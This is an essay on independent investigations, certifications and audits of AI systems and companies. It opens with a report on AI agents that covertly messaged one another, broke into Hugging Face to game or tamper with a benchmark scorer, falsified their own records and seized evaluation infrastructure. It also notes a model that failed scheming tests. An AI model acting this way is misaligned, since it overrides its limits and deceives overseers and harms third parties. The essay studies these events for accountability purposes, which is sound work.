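In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research were helping to assess the models' behaviour.

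In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood report that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke to staff. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the AI usage the analysis required, worth about $400,000 at list prices.

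The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 700 that had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. The agents had separate tasks, and no person or program had set them up as a team. They were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI was running, most of which never found the board. The investigators' data did not include all of the relevant activity, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

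They also concluded, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, that the agents most often broke in to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others were after shared infrastructure or credentials. This differs from early accounts, such as The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first disclosure, which said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

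The events leading up to the attack make this plausible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents could not complete their task honestly. Within about four hours, the agents had worked out a general method of producing the flags, after which a stolen answer key would have added little. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had obtained a flag by cheating, so they turned their attention to the scorer.

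The evidence for the motive comes mainly from the agents' chains of thought. Reading these is better than guessing from the agents' actions, but an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify their own records, with deliberately false entries in more than 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The false entries they saw were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans rather than the scorer. The falsification therefore probably doesn't overturn the finding about motive, though the investigators could only count the false entries they noticed.

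Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because that model had itself accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes the investigators' warning that they "cannot rule out" that the model lied or deliberately misled them. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and the analysing model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught that example and saw no outright lie, but nobody knows how many milder distortions they missed.

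OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The investigation added the numbers, an account of how the agents recruited and organised one another, and the revised motive. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) judged that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what outsiders already knew, and that the investigators' account contained far more new information.

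OpenAI chose the dates and agreed only to questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the company's planned repairs. The agreement did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May, or their compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. That exclusion matters because METR, in its proposal the previous month, had treated the origin of such behaviour in training as a central question. noze points out that no one has independently investigated the events of 19 July, when agents took over some of OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure.

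The investigators also could not experiment on the main model. OpenAI told them the model was unavailable even to its own researchers, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. This is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside could test whether the model would do the same thing under slightly different conditions.

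In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one commenter argued that no other industry would call the result independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and withhold future access. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate. Both points seem right. The findings about the week in July are detailed and in places embarrassing to OpenAI, which would be surprising in a whitewash, but they cover a small part of what happened.

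Readers cannot repeat the analysis because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the team published its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of the full report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. That may be true of the printed excerpts, but OpenAI has kept the full set of transcripts, so readers must trust that three people and a compromised model chose representative excerpts.

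### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR set out to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, each generation can help build the next one sooner, and developers and governments may have less time to notice dangers and respond.

METR's evaluation of Anthropic occupied about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw staff surveys, forecasts for a future model and test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data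 analysis.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the best model's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years of its former progress in one year.

The 1.9 figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave an even wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

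METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks when it summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. The restriction matters because much of the work that people want from AI lacks the clear answers that benchmark questions have.

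The estimate of AI's contribution is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but only tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors probably had more influence in late 2025.

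Including the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores make that interpretation much harder to defend. No outsider could have found this without the company's cooperation.

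METR wrote that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

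Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A competitor could use data on which parts of research AI speeds up, and by how much, to decide where to invest, and the resulting race would worsen the problem METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell which passages it removed mainly for safety and which mainly for business. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

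The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Readers can't see that evidence, so they can't interpret it for themselves.

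Cotra had argued in September that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a lazy or friendly one. If they publish their evidence, other scientists can judge the evaluators too. By that standard, the acceleration assessment did worse than the Hugging Face investigation, although METR had far more time for it and saw more kinds of data.

### The wording of the August risk report

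While at Anthropic, METR also reviewed the part of the company's August 2026 risk report about AI speeding up AI research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa compares this with a private version that METR also had. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

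METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate for the central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. If an estimate of 1.97 were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true value exceeded two would be a little under one half. Anthropic's belief that the figure was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough for "not yet" to convey the company's actual view.

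The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the two organisations disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

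This case gives the clearest reason of the three to have an outside reviewer. The fault was a difference between two documents, one of them confidential, so nobody could have found it by reading the public report. Anthropic's usual reasons for secrecy also don't seem to apply to a sentence about its own uncertainty, which would have told competitors and attackers very little.

Readers now know about the discrepancy, but they cannot compare the two versions or see how Anthropic constructed the indicator behind the 1.97. They also cannot tell whether the public versions of sections that METR did not review omit other cautious passages found in the private versions. Jurkovic and colleagues did a lighter review of the same report's section on misalignment, relying solely on the internal report. They could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but had much less chance of finding evidence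 that contradicted it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers also have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff publish technical guidance, organise workshops and help run a fund for AI safety research. The Forum does not audit its members and has no power to inspect their systems or penalise them.

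Under the Forum's classification of outside assessors, METR mostly checks the developer's own work when it reviews risk reports, but it mainly applied its own methods in the acceleration assessment. Under the guidance, each member may choose which kind of assessor to invite, or may invite none.

The Forum's other main function is to pass information between competitors. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, threats from people trying to misuse the systems, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one company discovers a way around its model's safeguards, for example, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them. This sharing is useful, and much of the information would be dangerous to publish. But the information goes to other developers, so customers and the public cannot use it to check whether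 a company's safety claims are true.

Cotra writes that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately, and that in practice they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. Evidence about the speed of research is probably the hardest to share privately. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to keep them from other AI developers, and the Forum consists of Anthropic's largest American competitors.

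## What does an AI certificate prove?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question. Few companies that sell AI will ever be examined that closely, and their customers usually have to rely on a certificate or an accountant's report. Either document shows that an outsider compared something, often the company's policies and routines, with a written standard and was satisfied that it met the standard. In those cases, customers who assume the auditor examined the AI product will think the audit covered much more than it did.

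### Four standards and a résumé tool

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC, published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 possible controls. The organisation records which it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

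The standard has no pass mark for a model, because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The vendor's résumé-screening tool, for example, had an impact ratio of 0.75. If the vendor's policy requires at least 0.8 and nobody acted on the result, an auditor who finds the record should report that the vendor isn't following its own system. But if the policy leaves the decision to a senior manager, who accepted 0.75 in writing and gave reasons, the auditor could find that the vendor conforms, even though the tool treats applicants the same way.

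The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out whom the system could harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (deal with the worst first). Companies adopt it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a vendor that calls itself "aligned with NIST" is giving its own assessment. A consultancy could check the claim, but it would first have to turn the framework's broad advice into testable criteria, and another consultancy might choose easier ones.

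SOC 2 is older and has little to do with AI. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria, and licensed accountants use them to examine a company's controls over its information systems. Every examination covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months. For the résumé tool, the accountant might check whether former employees can still log in and read applicants' files, but probably wouldn't look at the impact ratio.

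AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It is the only one of the four that requires someone outside the company to test how the product behaves.

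| Standard | What an outsider examines | What the company receives | What the employer buying the résumé tool might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, records | Certificate | The vendor has a procedure for handling biased results and follows it |
| NIST framework | Nothing, officially | Nothing official | The vendor says it follows the advice |
| SOC 2 | Controls over an information system | Accountant's report | The vendor restricts access to applicants' data |
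| AIUC-1 | Controls, and the behaviour of a chosen agent | Certificate | The agent resisted instructions hidden in test résumés |

### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but does not certify companies. Private certifiers do that, and an accreditation body decides whether they are competent and impartial. In the United States, that body is usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says it received its ISO 42001 certificate from Schellman, an audit firm that ANAB accredited.

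ANAB judges certifiers against standards too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any kind of management system, including those for product quality and food safety. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those who certify against ISO 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they calculate the time an audit needs. Without such rules, a firm experienced in inspecting factories could send the same people to audit a developer of language models.

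The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and watches some of its auditors at work, but it does not repeat their audits. ANAB's name on AWS's certificate is therefore evidence that Schellman knows how to audit a management system, but only indirect evidence about AWS.

The first certificates came before much of this was in place. ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB accredited the following May. Schellman audited both AWS, which had its certificate by November 2024, and Anthropic, which had its certificate by January 2025. It did so before ISO published the rules for these audits, and when hardly any auditor had experience with the standard. The early audits may still have been good, and later visits give the certifier a chance to find anything it missed.

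Certifiers now compete over accreditation. BSI (2026), a British certifier, advertised itself as the first to hold ISO 42001 accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies at once. Holding several accreditations helps a certifier sell in more markets, but it doesn't necessarily make its audits more thorough. A certifier can also issue ISO 42001 certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

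### AWS's certificate, from first visit to surveillance

An ISO 42001 audit has two stages. In the first, the certifier reads the company's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessments and list of controls, and decides whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, auditors interview staff and look at records to see whether people do what the documents require. For example, they might pick several recent product launches and ask for the impact assessment that should have preceded each one.

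Auditors call a departure from the standard a nonconformity. The company must correct any major nonconformities before it can get a certificate, and must have an acceptable plan for correcting any minor ones. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, a shorter visit that covers part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

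AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later "with no findings". On the usual schedule, its full recertification is due by late 2027. "No findings" is a good result, but it means that the auditors saw no departures from the standard in the sample they examined, not that they looked for faults in AWS's AI services and found none.

The 2024 certificate covered four services. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, Amazon Q Business is an office assistant, Amazon Textract reads scanned documents, and Amazon Transcribe turns speech into text. Suppose Transcribe makes twice as many mistakes with one regional accent as with another. The standard requires AWS to have a way to notice the problem and decide what to do about it. But the certificate doesn't include error rates, so a hospital that wants to dictate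 patient notes would have to get them elsewhere.

The certificate also does not cover what AWS's customers build. The résumé-tool vendor could run its product on Bedrock and truthfully tell employers that it uses a certified service, but Schellman would not have examined the vendor, its tool or the employer's cut-off.

AWS describes the certificate fairly modestly, as validation that it is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in its AI work. Some other companies' descriptions are easier to misunderstand. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, tells customers in an announcement that using certified AI services can demonstrate their commitment to responsibly developed technology. It states in a footnote that the certificate covers only the AI management system.

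### Anthropic's certificate and a failed safety test

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, calling it independent validation of a "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It said the framework included rigorous testing. That May, it published the results of Apollo Research's tests for scheming, which an early version of Claude Opus 4 had failed.

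These two facts are compatible. An ISO 42001 auditor checks whether a developer tests its models, whether the results reach someone with authority, and whether that person acts on them. By Anthropic's account, all of this happened before it released the model, so the failed test suggests, if anything, that the procedure worked.

A company could hold the same certificate, follow its procedure exactly, record that a senior manager has accepted a risk, and still release a model with the fault. The certificate would not help a customer find out whether the released Claude Opus 4 schemed, which would require tests of that version.

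Auditing the management system is still useful because a good procedure for testing and repair can improve every later version of a model. A test result applies to only one version, and developers replace models every few months. But the certificates alone don't show that certified companies build safer AI. Companies with careful safety programmes find certification easier and have more reason to seek it, so they might well have had better records than their competitors even without it.

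### Adding a test of the agent to SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The partners have yet to prove this. The offering is still in a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

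The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a public consultation the same month, and the accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Until the revision takes effect, nearly all of the AI expertise in the offering has to come from the AIUC-1 half.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how the certification works. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. The company and its assessors first choose which agents to cover, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps fill them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with realistic scenarios, for example by trying to make it leak data, invent facts or use its tools in unsafe ways. Finally, an auditor examines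 the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

AIUC and the auditor divide the work, and the auditor does the part that most resembles ISO 42001. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI assesses governance, policies and operational controls. AIUC runs the attacks on the agent. The division is sensible because accountants and certifiers know how to check controls and AIUC has built tools for attacking agents. But it also means that the company that wrote the standard and issues the certificate runs the most informative part of the certification, the test of what the agent does.

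An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months. Fin, a company whose customer-service agent holds one, notes in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. ISO 42001 requires no comparable tests of a product. Quarterly tests are an advantage, but a vendor that updates its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between tests. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

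CFO Dive reports that more than 900 technical tests of KPMG's aIQ Capture tool revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. The tests covered invented facts, harmful content and prompt injection, among other things. The reported result does not show how many lesser faults the testers found, or where they drew the line between major and moderate vulnerabilities.

A perfect score on 900 tests would still leave a fair amount of doubt about an AI agent. Suppose a tester makes 900 independent attempts, fairly drawn from real use, and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^900, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0033. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails less than once in 300 attempts, but an agent with 100,000 requests a month could still fail seriously about 330 times. If only 150 of the tests concern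 prompt injection, the limit for that kind of failure rises to about one in 50. Real attackers also look for weak points, so a random sample of ordinary use would probably underestimate how often the agent fails under attack.

Zeltser warns that a company can meet some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society with documents alone. The standard also does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. The résumé-tool vendor could certify the assistant that schedules interviews and leave out the agent that ranks applicants. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells audits, sees a similar danger in narrow audits generally. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

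### AIUC's interest in insurance

AIUC's business plan combines standards, audits and insurance. The company announced $15 million in funding in July 2025. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that insurance for AI agents could be a $500 billion market by 2030. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, whose co-founder Ben Mann is an investor in AIUC. Rajiv Dattani, another AIUC founder, was METR's chief operating officer.

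Kvist argues that insurance gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk. An agent that passes the audit could get better terms, much as a car with airbags does. If an insurer thinks the résumé-tool vendor has a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a $5 million claim, the expected cost is $100,000 a year (0.02 × $5 million). If the changes needed for certification halve that chance, the insurer saves an average of $50,000 a year and can pass some of that on as a lower premium. A vendor that has to spend $70,000 on certification would need another reason to buy it, such as a customer who requires it.

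AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The ISO scheme divides such roles among separate organisations. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC has a reason to want many vendors to pass, since each one is a potential insurance customer.

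AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay when a certified agent caused damage. This is a better answer than a rating agency could have given, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that, according to AIUC, its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and are backed by established insurers. If those insurers bear most of the losses, they have the strongest reason to check AIUC's work, and AIUC could collect fees for years before they noticed that its certificates were too generous. Losses above the limit would fall on someone else, so the incentive to certify carefully is weakest for the largest disasters.

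Kvist also compares AIUC with the independent bodies that crash-test cars. Insurers fund the best-known American one, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which generally buys the cars it tests and publishes both good and bad ratings. A carmaker cannot keep a weak model out of the tests by declining to apply. With AIUC-1, the vendor applies, chooses the agent to be tested, and gets help fixing problems before the test. Customers usually see only the resulting certificates.

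### Who asks for certificates

Demand for certificates comes mainly from corporate buyers. Sigman writes that large companies increasingly ask about AI governance before they choose a supplier, and Zeltser thinks such requests are the clearest reason for a vendor to pursue AIUC-1. A certificate saves both sides work, because the vendor can send one document to fifty customers instead of filling in fifty questionnaires. It also protects the purchasing manager, who can later show that the supplier had the expected credentials. A certificate can provide both benefits without being very informative. To judge how much it reveals about a vendor, a buyer would want to know how many applicants fail.

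Demand from clients also draws audit firms into the market. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that Schellman sought ISO 42001 accreditation because its clients were planning large investments in AI. KPMG announced that, along with having its tool certified, it would join the consortium of companies that helps shape AIUC-1. Standards bodies routinely rely on the companies that use their standards, but this gives certified firms some influence over how hard the next version will be to meet.

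Audits could help insurers set prices, but insurers have made little use of them so far. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) reports that most policies are "silent" on AI. Their wording doesn't mention it, so an insurer may be covering AI risks without having priced them. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would gain if companies bought explicit cover. But *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) describes a similar picture from the brokers' side, with dedicated AI policies becoming more common while much of the risk is still spread across cyber, professional liability, directors' liability and older kinds of cover.

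Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that insurance is not yet a practical way to increase the use of audits. Insurers could reward companies for good audits if they knew which audits predict fewer losses, but they need more and better audits to learn this. The Partnership expects insurance to increase demand for audits eventually and wants insurers and policymakers to speed this up.

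It also finds that insurance will mainly address legal liability, which seriously limits how well it protects the people on whom companies use AI. If the résumé tool rejects a qualified woman and she never learns why, she will probably not sue. The insurer then has no claim to pay and little reason to make the vendor repair the tool. The same is true of harms that are legal, and of harms that affect many people but are too small for any one of them to hire a lawyer.

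Investors could ask for certificates for much the same reason as insurers, since a lawsuit or a failed product would reduce the value of their shares. There is less sign that they do. According to Wahl's summary, the Partnership addresses its recommendations partly to investors, which suggests that it thinks they could ask for more.

Demand for outside assurance is low overall. Pratt, writing for the Partnership, attributes this to unclear regulatory expectations, poor awareness of AI risks and of what assurers offer, and companies' fear of exposing proprietary systems. Wahl's summary adds that developers have their own testing teams and may see no need for another. Pratt rejects the idea that companies deploying AI don't care about risk. Pratt may be right, but demand would also be low if companies cared about risk and doubted that an outside audit would reduce it.

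The Partnership asked people at its 2026 workshop in Glasgow what would help. Of 76 respondents, 46 per cent chose legislation and 41 per cent chose transparency measures, such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports. That is a difference of about four people, so the order means little. Fewer chose insurance or a legal safe harbour, which would shield companies from some lawsuits if their systems had passed an outside review. Among attendees, 52 per cent named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. People who attend a summit on AI standards are more likely than most to sell or favour assurance, so the poll is better evidence of what the profession wants than of what its customers would buy.

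Assurers also told the workshop that monitoring after deployment is the service clients request least. One likely reason is that a certificate helps to close a sale, while monitoring costs money after the sale and can only reveal problems. Many faults appear only in use. For example, the employer might raise the résumé tool's cut-off in a month with many applicants, and the impact ratio could fall from 0.75 to 0.6 with no change to the code. The vendor's ISO 42001 certificate would remain valid, and neither the vendor nor the employer would know about the drop unless someone was watching the selection rates.

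## What have audits of hiring and health tools shown?

A certificate for a management system does not cover a tool's effects on the people it assesses. Audits of hiring tools usually start with those effects, by measuring the share of each group that the tool selects. Two well-known vendors passed outside audits in 2020: HireVue, which scores recorded interviews, and pymetrics, which scores online games. Researchers have since obtained four years of pymetrics's real decisions, so it is possible to compare an auditor's conclusion with what happened to applicants.

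### The four-fifths rule

The résumé tool's impact ratio of 0.75 for women compared with men would fail the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) combines the rule with a test of statistical significance, which checks whether chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A low ratio can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

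The result depends heavily on whose applicants the auditor counts. Suppose two employers use the same vendor's tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 216 of 400 (54%) | 0.90 |
| Pooled | 260 of 500 (52%) | 251 of 500 (50.2%) | 0.97 |

Employer A fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance by the usual test (a score of about 2.7, against a threshold of 1.96). It selected 35 women, but would have selected 50 at the rate it selected men. Pooling the two employers' data gives a ratio of 0.97, higher than either employer's own, because 80% of the women applied to Employer B, which selects a larger share of both sexes. An auditor who received only the pooled data would report that the tool treats men and women almost equally.

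The federal guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. A vendor with many clients can easily supply one file that pools their data, so the auditor has to ask for the data broken down by employer and job.

### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited one HireVue product in April and May 2020. It examined whether HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, including students, were fair and free of bias. Applicants answered questions on a webcam and played games, and algorithms turned the results into scores for eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the use case ORCAA examined, the employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest-ranked and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

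ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) calls the audit process an extended conversation. The auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its data scientists, psychologists and lawyers. They also spoke to a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical applicants. They asked each person or group how the algorithm could fail and how that would affect them, then agreed with HireVue on which concerns to address first.

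ORCAA did not examine the algorithms' code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company had not restricted the auditors and that their approach focused on how the algorithm affects people. O'Neil declined to comment. HireVue paid for the audit, but ORCAA's report does not give the fee.

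ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its evidence on bias was mainly HireVue's account of its own testing. HireVue said it checked impact ratios by sex, age, race and ethnicity before and during use, and would not release an assessment with a large and statistically significant gap. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, by Alex Engler, points out that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently.

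The interviews led to more specific findings. About 5 per cent of videos contained too little usable speech to score, so HireVue set them aside for a person to review, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue found that much of the difference arose because minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". It then let the algorithm score these answers, which closed the gap in referrals to human reviewers. This may not have helped the applicants, since a person might have scored a short answer more generously than the algorithm did.

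The list of completed repairs also came from HireVue, and ORCAA said openly that it had accepted the company's word.

HireVue released the eight-page report in January 2021. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, people had to sign a legal agreement to read it. A HireVue press release, which was easier to obtain, quoted ORCAA's favourable sentence and described the audited assessment as a "representative use case". Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, also called it representative.

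ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case because difficult cases are more instructive. ORCAA had also left out the company's custom assessments, which predict outcomes a client chooses, such as sales or performance reviews. Engler thought the audit had missed the kinds of model most likely to be biased, and he accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

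HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied this. Zuloaga told The Markup that the press release had specified the scenario, that ORCAA had asked to study a single case, and that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Other auditors were unhappy too. Liz O'Sullivan of Arthur, which monitors AI systems, said that using ORCAA's careful analysis as marketing undermined the whole field.

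HireVue disclosed that the audit concerned early-career candidates. But its use of the word "representative" contradicted the auditor and encouraged customers to apply the result to products that nobody had audited. ORCAA bears some responsibility too, because its statement that the assessments work as advertised was likely to be quoted and suggested more testing than it had done.

HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments, which was probably the most welcome news in the announcement. The audit deserves little credit for this change, because HireVue presented it as a separate decision and ORCAA recorded that it had begun before the audit.

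### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics asks applicants to play games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, it typically has 50 to 100 of the client's successful employees play the same games. The model then identifies applicants who play like those employees. Before releasing a model, pymetrics checks it against the four-fifths rule using a reference group, usually more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex. If the model fails, pymetrics trains another.

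In the summer of 2020, a team at Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson examined whether the company's software really worked this way. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, divided this into five questions:

- Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the check?
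- Could an employee release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the check?

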